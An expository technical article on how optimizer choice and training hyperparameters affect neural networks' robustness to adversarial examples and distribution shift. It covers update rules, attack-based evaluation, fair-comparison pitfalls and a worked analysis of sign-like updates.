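# How optimizers and training hyperparameters affect adversarial and distribution-shift robustness

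## Optimizers, hyperparameters and two kinds of robustness

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights through many small changes that lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels of the training data. The optimizer is the rule that computes each change from information about the loss. Its hyperparameters are settings that a developer picks before training, such as the learning rate. Developers usually judge both by how fast the loss falls and by accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution accuracy). Neither measures robustness, which is the ability to stay accurate when the inputs change. Adversarial robustness is this ability for inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause errors, and distribution-shift robustness is the same ability for inputs from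 a different source, such as a new camera.

The optimizer can affect robustness because training data rarely determine a unique set of weights. For example, if a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both features always equal the label in the training data, every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (10, −10) it ends at (10.5, −9.5). The two models give the same outputs on test data from the same source, because the features are equal there too. But adding 0.1 to the first feature and subtracting 0.1 from the second leaves the first model's output unchanged and raises the second's by 2.

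Large networks have far more of this freedom. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

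D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified. They distinguish it from cases where the data favour a bad cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier that ignores the ink loses some test accuracy. When the data don't favour one cue over another, changing the optimizer could alter robustness without changing test accuracy.

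Unlike a random seed, which picks among the solutions haphazardly, an optimizer may consistently favor some of them. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They used SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, and tuned each separately. Although all three runs began from identical weights, the Shampoo network forgot less of the earlier tasks and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions. This is a toy experiment about forgetting, which they present as close to a thought experiment. In *Same Error, Different Function*, a 2026 study of financial time series, the optimizer determined which near-optimal function training produced, even when test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

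### The update rules

Write $w_t$ for the weights after step $t$, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss on the current batch of examples. The gradient has one entry per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps the other way, usually with momentum. The documentation of the software library PyTorch, in PyTorch's *SGD*, gives a rule that in its basic form reads:

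$$m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t$$

Here $m_t$ is a running sum of gradients, and $\mu$, often 0.9, controls how slowly old gradients fade. Under a constant gradient, $\mu = 0.9$ eventually makes each step ten times as long as it would be without momentum. Gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel.

RMSProp gives each weight its own step size. In the basic version of PyTorch's *RMSprop*, with all operations entry by entry:

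$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The vector $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, $\beta_2$ sets the length of its memory, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined this scaling with a running average of the gradient itself:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

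The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero: $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The defaults are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. If all gradients grow by some factor, the factor cancels. In ordinary conditions, no weight moves by much more than $\eta$ in one step. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001. SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about $\eta$.

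If Adam keeps no memory of past gradients ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$) and $\epsilon = 0$, it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which makes it signGD. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) analyses signGD as a simplified stand-in for Adam and RMSProp. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) points out that Adam behaves like SGD with momentum when $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$.

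AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, the practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step. In plain SGD, a developer gets the same effect by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights (L2 regularization) to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that this equivalence fails for Adam. The penalty's gradient goes into the running averages along with everything else, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW keeps the shrinkage apart:

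$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\, w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. In the original algorithm, a schedule scales the decay, but the base learning rate does not. On image classification, the change lowered Adam's test error by 15% in relative terms, so some of the gap between Adam and SGD in earlier studies may have come from regularization.

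Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. One can write any matrix as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which say how strongly $M$ acts along each direction. Muon builds a momentum matrix $M_t$ as SGD does, then sets all its singular values to about 1:

$$W_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\, W_{t-1} - \eta\, O_t, \qquad O_t \approx UV^\top$$

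*NorMuon* (2025) defines the ideal $O_t$ as the orthogonal matrix closest to $M_t$. If the momentum has singular values of 10 and 0.1, both directions now get equal steps. An exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon divides $M_t$ by its overall size and then repeats the following, typically five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each round turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. With the default coefficients in PyTorch's *Muon* (3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315), one round multiplies a small singular value by at most 3.44, and five rounds multiply it by at most about 485. Very weak directions can therefore stay well below 1, so "equal steps" is an idealization. Its accuracy depends on the singular values during training, which *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked in language models with 77 million to 2.8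 billion parameters. In the experiments of *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026), Muon did worse at pretraining without momentum. Muon applies only to the weight matrices of hidden layers. Biases and embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, need another optimizer, usually AdamW.

### Batch size, learning rate and weight decay

The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the optimizer averages into $g_t$. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of the full gradient but more steps per pass through the data. Loshchilov and Hutter used batches of 128 images, while the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese developer of language models, was trained with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens (word fragments). The noise slows training, but according to *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) it also helps determine the path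 training takes. Pascanu and colleagues recount an older argument that the noise keeps SGD out of narrow minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply.

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and developers vary it during training. For its smaller model, DeepSeek raised it over the first 2,000 steps and then held it at 0.00027 for most of the run. The same learning rate has different effects under different optimizers because SGD multiplies the gradient by it, whereas in Adam it is roughly the distance each weight moves per step.

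Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. In the formulas above, it shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, so changing the learning rate also changes the decay. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, each step removes 0.01% of every weight, and a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 6,900 steps.

### Attacks, corruptions and natural shifts

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that a network gets wrong although the change $\delta$ is too small to alter the right answer. Researchers limit $x + \delta$ to a ball of radius $r$ around the original input $x$. The L2 ball allows any change whose length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ is at most $r$, so an attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels. The L-infinity ball limits each entry separately, $|\delta_i| \le r$, so all pixels may change by up to $r$ at once. For a colour image of 32 by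 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the common L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the radius of 0.5 that researchers often use for L2 attacks on such images. Adversarial accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the norm and the radius.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every pixel by $r$ in the direction that raises the loss. It takes little compute, but it can miss errors when the loss is curved inside the ball.

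Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. Whenever a step leaves the ball, PGD returns to the nearest point inside. Researchers often run it from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one search for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and one random search that needs no gradients. It counts an input as robust only if all four fail, so a network can't appear robust by defeating just one method.

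These methods also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs and improves the input by trial and error.

An adversarial attack is tailored to the network it targets, whereas a synthetic corruption applies the same fixed image processing whatever the network. The pixelation in the ResNet experiment is a synthetic corruption from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies such corruptions to ImageNet photos. A natural distribution shift is a change in real data. D'Amour and colleagues studied one using ten classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The classifiers differed only in their random initialization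 before the last stage of training, yet their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

For natural shifts, researchers often measure effective robustness, which is how far accuracy on the new data falls above or below what in-distribution accuracy predicts. These comparisons are complicated by variation between random seeds. On pixelated images, single runs varied with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a gap of that size between two optimizers could be due to chance.

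### Sharpness and input sensitivity

Sharpness is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights move and the data stay fixed. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If that eigenvalue is $h$, moving the weights a distance $s$ from a minimum in the worst direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$. A flat solution has a small $h$.

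Input sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. Researchers measure it by the size of the gradient with respect to the input, or by a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on the change in output per unit of change in input.

Sharpness and input sensitivity are different quantities, as the two-feature model shows. With squared-error loss, the Hessian depends only on the training inputs, so the solutions (0.5, 0.5) and (10.5, −9.5) are equally sharp, but the second is twenty times as sensitive to its input. Deep networks are more complicated, and whether flatness goes along with low input sensitivity in them is still an open question.

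### The optimizers in use in 2026

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for large language models, but according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Muon has begun to replace it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using Muon for most parameters and AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head and the normalization weights. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large model, describes a similar division. The change is far from complete, and *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* still calls Adam and AdamW the de facto choice. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Motif 3 publish their methods, but closed laboratories mostly do not say which optimizers they use.

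Developers are switching to Muon because it trains models faster. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is nearly twice as fast as Adam and SGD, and a large training run takes millions of hours of processor time. But a faster optimizer can have side effects. *Motif 3* describes a correction that was needed because Muon let the scores inside the network's attention layers grow too large. That problem was visible during training. A loss of robustness would not show up in the training loss or in ordinary test accuracy, so a developer who didn't test for it would release the model without noticing.

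On seven datasets, Ma and colleagues found that SGD, Adam and RMSProp gave similar test accuracy, but the networks trained with SGD were much more robust to noise and attacks. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon did best on average on corrupted images and text. They gave each optimizer the same training budget but did not equalize accuracy on clean data, so we can't tell how much of Muon's advantage comes from robustness and how much from higher clean accuracy.

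## What a fair comparison of optimizers must hold fixed

A robustness gap between two optimizers can come from unequal clean accuracy. It can also arise because one optimizer had better settings, trained for longer, got more attempts, or faced an attack that malfunctioned. Researchers have to rule out these causes before they can attribute the gap to the update rule.

### Tuning and Adam's epsilon

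Testing the same learning rates with every optimizer can favor one of them. If a researcher tries 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with both SGD and Adam, SGD may get three usable settings and Adam only one. At 0.1, Adam moves nearly every weight by about 0.1 per step, which is usually far too much. Choi and colleagues therefore gave each optimizer its own search range and checked that the best values did not lie at the edges.

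They also argued that some rankings are impossible if the search is wide enough. One optimizer includes another if some choice of settings brings its steps as close as desired to the other's. SGD with momentum includes plain SGD, since $\mu$ can be 0. Adam includes SGD with momentum through $\epsilon$, the constant in its denominator. Set $\beta_1 = \mu$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and the learning rate to $\epsilon\,\eta\,(1-\mu^t)$, where the last factor cancels Adam's start-up correction. Adam's update becomes:

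$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\mu)}{1 + |g_t|/\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the running sum of gradients that SGD with momentum uses. As $\epsilon$ grows, the denominator approaches 1, so the update approaches that of SGD with momentum. With constant gradients of 1 and 0.001 and no momentum, $\epsilon = 1000$ gives steps of $0.999\eta$ and $0.001\eta$, almost the same as SGD's.

A full search over Adam's settings therefore covers everything SGD can do, so the best Adam run can't be worse than the best SGD run on the metric the search optimizes. But if a researcher tunes for clean accuracy, Adam with a small $\epsilon$ could match SGD's accuracy and still produce a less robust network.

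Choi and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 image classification, where an earlier study had found higher test error for Adam and RMSProp than for SGD. They reproduced the gap when they tuned only the initial learning rate, but it disappeared when they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$. However, their final range for Adam's $\epsilon$ was $10^6$ to $10^{10}$, which is so large that Adam was effectively SGD with momentum. In separate runs, they closed the gap by tuning the learning rate schedule and leaving the other settings as in the earlier study, so Adam could also match SGD while remaining adaptive.

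To isolate the effect of adaptivity, researchers have to restrict $\epsilon$. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja et al., 2022) kept it between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-3}$ in its main experiments. Such a restriction tests whether rescaling each weight's step leads to worse solutions, not whether Adam could match SGD if tuned without limits. When $\epsilon$ was raised in a side experiment, Adam's accuracy on shifted data moved towards that of SGD with momentum, as expected if the rescaling caused the gap. Any limit on $\epsilon$ is imprecise, though, because its effect depends on its size relative to the gradients. For a weight with gradients of about 0.0001, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 already removes most of the rescaling.

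### Equal budget, equal accuracy or equal loss

Optimizers learn at different speeds, so the result of a comparison depends on which moments of training it compares. In this invented example, accuracy on shifted data is always 20 points below clean accuracy, whichever optimizer trained the network:

| Optimizer | Passes through the data | Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data |
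|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 20 | 0.10 | 90% | 70% |
| SGD | 20 | 0.30 | 87% | 67% |
| SGD | 30 | 0.20 | 90% | 70% |
| SGD | 40 | 0.10 | 92% | 72% |

After 20 passes over the training data, Adam is 3 points more robust than SGD. At equal clean accuracy they tie, and at equal training loss SGD leads by 2 points. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing at an equal budget shows what a developer gets for a given amount of computation. Comparing at equal training loss shows whether the optimizers reach different solutions among those that fit the training data equally well. Only comparing at equal clean accuracy shows whether the choice of optimizer affects robustness beyond its effect on clean accuracy, and the tie indicates no such effect here.

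Optimizers can differ greatly in training speed. On one language-modelling task, Choi and colleagues found that Adam needed only 60% as many steps as SGD with momentum to reach a target error. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the optimizers were about equally fast. A training budget that is fair on one task can therefore stop SGD too early on another.

Matching models on accuracy can still leave the comparison unfair. Naganuma and colleagues sorted models into ten bins by in-distribution accuracy and compared optimizers within each bin. If the bins evenly divide the range from 0 to 100%, two models in the same bin can differ by almost 10 percentage points, and part of that difference will carry over to the shifted data. Matching can also pair one optimizer's typical runs with another's luckiest runs.

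### Stopping time, schedules and weight decay

If a network starts to overfit after some point, a fast optimizer reaches that point sooner and trains longer past it under a fixed budget. Early stopping avoids this by keeping the weights from when validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out data from the training source) was highest. Naganuma and colleagues checked whether early stopping changed their results on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which one style appears only at test time. It made little difference to Adam, so overlong training did not explain Adam's lower accuracy there.

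Results differed on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two classes, where the colour that goes with a class in training mostly goes with the other class at test time. When training with Adam continued past the early stopping point, validation accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, so Adam's measured robustness on this dataset depends partly on the stopping rule.

The learning rate schedule can also change which optimizer scores higher. On Amazon-WILDS, where a model predicts star ratings from product reviews, Naganuma and colleagues measured accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. With the benchmark's default schedule, SGD with momentum reached 54.67% and Adam 52.00%. With a cosine schedule both reached 54.67%, and with a stepwise schedule that included a gradual warm-up, Adam led by 53.33% to 50.67%. These scores move in steps of 1.33 points, so each lead is only two steps.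 On CivilComments-WILDS, a benchmark for detecting toxic comments, SGD with momentum led under all eight schedules.

Adam can make an L2 penalty shrink some weights much more than others. Suppose two weights both equal 1, their noisy gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.001, and an L2 penalty adds 0.0001 to each gradient. Under SGD, the penalty pulls both weights towards zero by $0.0001\eta$ per step. Adam divides this pull by the typical gradient size, so it becomes about $0.0001\eta$ for the first weight and $0.1\eta$ for the second. AdamW avoids this thousandfold difference by applying weight decay separately, without dividing it by the gradient size.

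An experiment that gives SGD and Adam the same L2 coefficient varies the regularization along with the optimizer. On Amazon-WILDS, Naganuma and colleagues measured 52.67% for Adam and 53.33% for both AdamW and SGD with momentum. The form of weight decay could account for the whole 0.66-point gap, but the standard deviation across Adam's runs is larger, at 0.77 points.

### Attacks that fail for numerical reasons

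Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs on which an attack fails, and an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. An optimizer can affect the attack's strength by changing the scale of the network's outputs.

A classifier computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. With two classes and a margin $\Delta = z_y - z_{\text{other}}$ between the logits, that gradient is:

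$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{other}} - z_y), \qquad 1-p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

The factor $1-p_y$ is 0.0067 at a margin of 5, 0.000045 at 10 and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at 20. In exact arithmetic a small factor does no harm, because PGD in the L-infinity ball uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so beyond a margin of about 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit disappears. At a margin of 110, the other class's probability is too small for 32-bit arithmetic and also becomes 0. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD stays where it started. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of rounding and underflow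 as a key reason why cross-entropy attacks overstate robustness.

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the same adversarial examples exist, but a margin of 11 on some image becomes 110 and PGD finds none of them. A defence called defensive distillation made the logits $T$ times larger by training the network with them divided by a "temperature" $T$ and dropping the division at test time. According to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), the resulting network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

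Optimizers can produce the same effect by accident. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss further by enlarging its logits. Optimizers that differ in speed or weight decay may therefore produce networks with different logit margins, and a weak attack would make the network with larger margins look more robust.

A poorly chosen attack can overstate robust accuracy by more than 38 percentage points. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports results for a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. At an L-infinity radius of 0.031, the network kept 78.94% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Replacing that loss with the plain difference between logits, with the same number of steps and restarts, lowered accuracy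 to about 40%, close to the 40.22% under AutoAttack. Almost every entry of the original network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD's estimate far more accurate.

One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses a loss that is immune to this problem:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 10 scales the numerator and denominator equally, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Yu and colleagues instead keep the cross-entropy loss but first rescale each input's logits according to the gap between the two largest.

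Large logits are one cause of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences published at one conference relied on masking by design. They broke six completely and one partially. They also listed five warning signs:

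- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the radius fails on some inputs.

A network that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out.

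Yu and colleagues call AutoAttack the de facto standard for measuring adversarial robustness. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, all but one had lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. They recommend it as a minimum test, since a stronger attack may exist for any given network. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench allows for this by listing both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated, for more than 120 models.

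Even with a strong attack, a badly chosen radius can hide differences between optimizers, as it does when every network scores near 0%. Testing at several radii avoids this.

### Which runs to report

After tuning, a researcher has hundreds of models and reports a few. Choosing those few by their accuracy on the shifted test data is called oracle selection. It shows how well an optimizer can do when the best model is known in advance, but a developer who has no data from the new source can't choose that way.

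The method used to select models can create a difference between optimizers. On ColoredMNIST, Naganuma and colleagues averaged each optimizer's ten best models. With oracle selection, Adam scored 52.39%, about what guessing between two classes would give, and SGD with momentum scored 29.80%. When they selected models by validation accuracy on the training source, the scores were 10.08% and 10.04%, which reduced Adam's lead from more than 20 points to 0.04.

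Reporting only the best of many trials favours whichever optimizer got more of them. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 trials is on average 3.1 points above the mean, and the best of 100 is 5.0 points above it. Naganuma and colleagues ran 699 trials for Adam and 200 for SGD with momentum on one image benchmark, OfficeHome. That imbalance favours Adam, so it can't explain a lead for SGD. To avoid bias from unequal numbers of trials, Choi and colleagues ran up to 500 trials per optimizer, drew many random samples of a fixed size from them, and averaged the best result in each sample.

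Random seeds also add noise. On PACS, Adam scored 81.20%, 87.06% and 85.69% with three seeds, and SGD with momentum scored 86.47%, 86.47% and 87.74%. With one seed each, Adam could have come out 0.6 points ahead or 6.5 points behind. The averages differ by 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.8, which is weak evidence that the optimizers differ. On the pixelated ImageNet photos, each optimizer would need 12 seeds to bring the standard error of the difference below 1 point, given the spread between seeds.

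### A checklist

- Tune each optimizer over its own range with the same number of trials, and report the ranges, including any limit on $\epsilon$.
- Tune the schedule, stopping time and weight decay separately for each optimizer.
- Report clean accuracy, training loss and compute beside every robustness score, and say which of them the comparison holds equal.
- Use AutoAttack or another attack that does not depend on the scale of the logits, and test several radii.
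- Select models without looking at the shifted test data.
- Once the settings are final, train again with new seeds and report the spread.

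## Why sign-like updates put weight on directions the data barely uses

If the training data never vary along some direction in input space, a linear model's weight on that direction doesn't affect the training loss. Gradient descent leaves that weight at its initial value, but SignGD can push it away from zero, which makes the model easier to attack without changing its fit to the training data. Ma and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the networks they trained with SGD were more robust than those they trained with Adam or RMSProp, though their derivation covers only linear models.

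### Weights that don't affect the fit

Suppose each image has three pixels and the middle pixel is always the average of its neighbours, so that $x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 = 0$. Extra weight along the direction (1, −2, 1) doesn't change the output on these images, but an attacker can exploit it, as in the earlier model with two identical features.

Photographs have a similar redundancy. One can write any image as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform brightness (the lowest frequency) to fine checkerboards (the highest), and high frequencies contribute very little to natural images. For three pixels, the discrete cosine transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into waves, gives three patterns:

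$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,1,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(1,-2,1)$$

The model's weights along these patterns are $\tilde w_0, \tilde w_1, \tilde w_2$. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so the weight vector has the same length in pixel and frequency coordinates.

Suppose a linear rule with weights $\tilde w^*$ produces the labels, and the strengths of the three patterns vary independently around zero with variances $\sigma_0^2$, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 0$. If the loss is half the squared error, the standard risk, meaning the expected loss on unaltered inputs, is:

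$$R_s = \tfrac12 \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(\tilde w_i - \tilde w_i^*)^2$$

The third weight drops out because its variance is zero. The adversarial risk is the expected loss when an attacker moves each input by up to an L2 distance $r$ in the worst direction. A change $\delta$ shifts the output by $w\cdot\delta$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along $w$ and then equals $r\|w\|_2$. If the model fits perfectly, this shift is its only error, so:

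$$R_a = \tfrac{r^2}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2$$

Among models with zero standard risk, robustness to L2 attacks therefore depends only on the length of the weight vector, and the most robust model has $\tilde w_2 = 0$.

### What taking signs does to a zero gradient

The gradient of the standard risk along pattern $i$ is $\sigma_i^2(\tilde w_i - \tilde w_i^*)$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in that weight by $1-\eta\sigma_i^2$. When the variance is zero, the factor is 1, so $\tilde w_2$ never moves. In real data the variance is usually small rather than zero, but the weight still barely moves. With a variance of $10^{-6}$ and a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 69 million steps to halve the error.

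Gradient descent doesn't find the most robust solution either, because it keeps its random initial weights in directions the data doesn't use. If there are $d$ such directions and the initial weights have variance $s^2$, these leftover weights add about $r^2ds^2/2$ to the adversarial risk. Starting from zero removes this term. A weight penalty would also shrink the leftover weights, but it would pull the useful weights away from their correct values.

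SignGD takes signs pixel by pixel. To see the effect, define:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,\sigma_0^2(\tilde w_0 - \tilde w_0^*), \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\sigma_1^2(\tilde w_1 - \tilde w_1^*)$$

The gradients for the three pixel weights are then $A+B$, $A$ and $A-B$. Along the unused pattern (1, −2, 1) they cancel, since $(A+B) - 2A + (A-B) = 0$. Their signs need not cancel. The component of the sign vector along the unused pattern is:

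$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\,\big[\operatorname{sign}(A+B) - 2\operatorname{sign}(A) + \operatorname{sign}(A-B)\big]$$

When $|A| > |B|$, all three signs agree and the sum is zero. When $|B| > |A|$, the outer two signs are opposite and cancel, which leaves $-2\operatorname{sign}(A)/\sqrt6$. Each step then moves $\tilde w_2$ by about $0.82\eta$, although the loss doesn't depend on $\tilde w_2$.

This leak depends on the choice of coordinates. If a developer fed the model the strengths of the three patterns instead of the pixels, the third gradient entry and its sign would be zero, so signGD would not change that weight. SignGD therefore has no built-in preference for high frequencies. It affects them in pixel coordinates because each frequency involves several pixels, and taking signs destroys the proportions that made the pixel gradients cancel. Gradient descent follows the same path in both coordinate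 systems.

### A worked example

Ma and colleagues tested the analysis with variances (0.01, 0.0025, 0) and true weights (5, 10, 0). They started every optimizer from (0.01, −0.01, 0.02) with a learning rate of 0.01. At the start, $|A|$ is about 0.029 and $|B|$ about 0.018. Stepping through the updates by hand, with exact gradients, gives this path for signGD:

| Step | Movement of the pixel weights up to this step | $\tilde w_0$ | $\tilde w_1$ | $\tilde w_2$ |
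|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| about 112 | all three rise | 1.95 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| about 640 | first two rise, third falls | 5.00 | 7.46 | −4.29 |
| about 820 | first rises, third falls, middle one alternates | 5.00 | 10.00 | −4.29 |

The leak begins around step 112, when $|A|$ falls below $|B|$, and ends when $\tilde w_0$ reaches its correct value and starts to oscillate. Nothing corrects $\tilde w_2$ afterwards. In pixel coordinates, the signGD weights end near (8.2, 6.4, −5.9), while the gradient descent weights tend to about (10.0, 2.9, −4.2). Both sets of weights give the same output whenever the middle pixel is the average of the other two.

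The squared length of the weight vector is about 143.4 for signGD and 125 for gradient descent, a ratio of 1.147. Ma and colleagues measured 1.146, using gradients from 1,000 sampled inputs per step. Their general formula for the case where $|A|$ starts out larger than $|B|$ is:

$$\frac{R_a(\text{signGD})}{R_a(\text{GD})} \approx 1 + C\,\frac{\tilde w_1^{*2}}{\tilde w_0^{*2}+\tilde w_1^{*2}}, \qquad \frac34\Big(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)^2 \le C \le 3\Big(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)^2$$

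For the example, this gives a range of 1.04 to 1.15. (The paper's main text prints $\tilde w_0^*$ in the numerator, which would give 1.01 to 1.04. The appendix has the correct form.) The lower limit would require $|A|$ and $|B|$ to be exactly equal throughout the leak, so the value should be near the upper limit, as the measured value is.

The effect is modest, since a risk ratio of 1.146 means that the same attack shifts signGD's output by only 7% more. If the initial weights are small and $\sigma_1^2$ is less than a third of $\sigma_0^2$, as the analysis assumes and as is plausible for images, the ratio cannot exceed 9/7, or about 1.29, in three dimensions. Ma and colleagues give no closed-form solution for signGD in more dimensions, where there could be many more unused directions.

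This result depends on the assumption about initial weights. If $\tilde w_2$ had started at 4 instead of 0.02, the same leak would have moved it to about −0.3, and signGD would have produced the more robust model.

In the experiment, Adam followed nearly the same path as signGD for the two useful weights, and it also moved the unused weight until $\tilde w_0$ began to oscillate. Adam and RMSProp both ended with higher adversarial risk than gradient descent, but they are faster. Gradient descent needs about 27,700 steps to halve the error in $\tilde w_1$, whereas signGD reaches the correct value in about 820. Ignoring the size of each gradient makes sign-like updates faster, but also makes them move the unused weight.

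### Features that appear only once

Rare features create a similar problem. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues constructed a classification task on which adaptive methods and SGD both fit the training data perfectly but behave differently on new examples. In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), Khoury calculated how robust the two solutions are.

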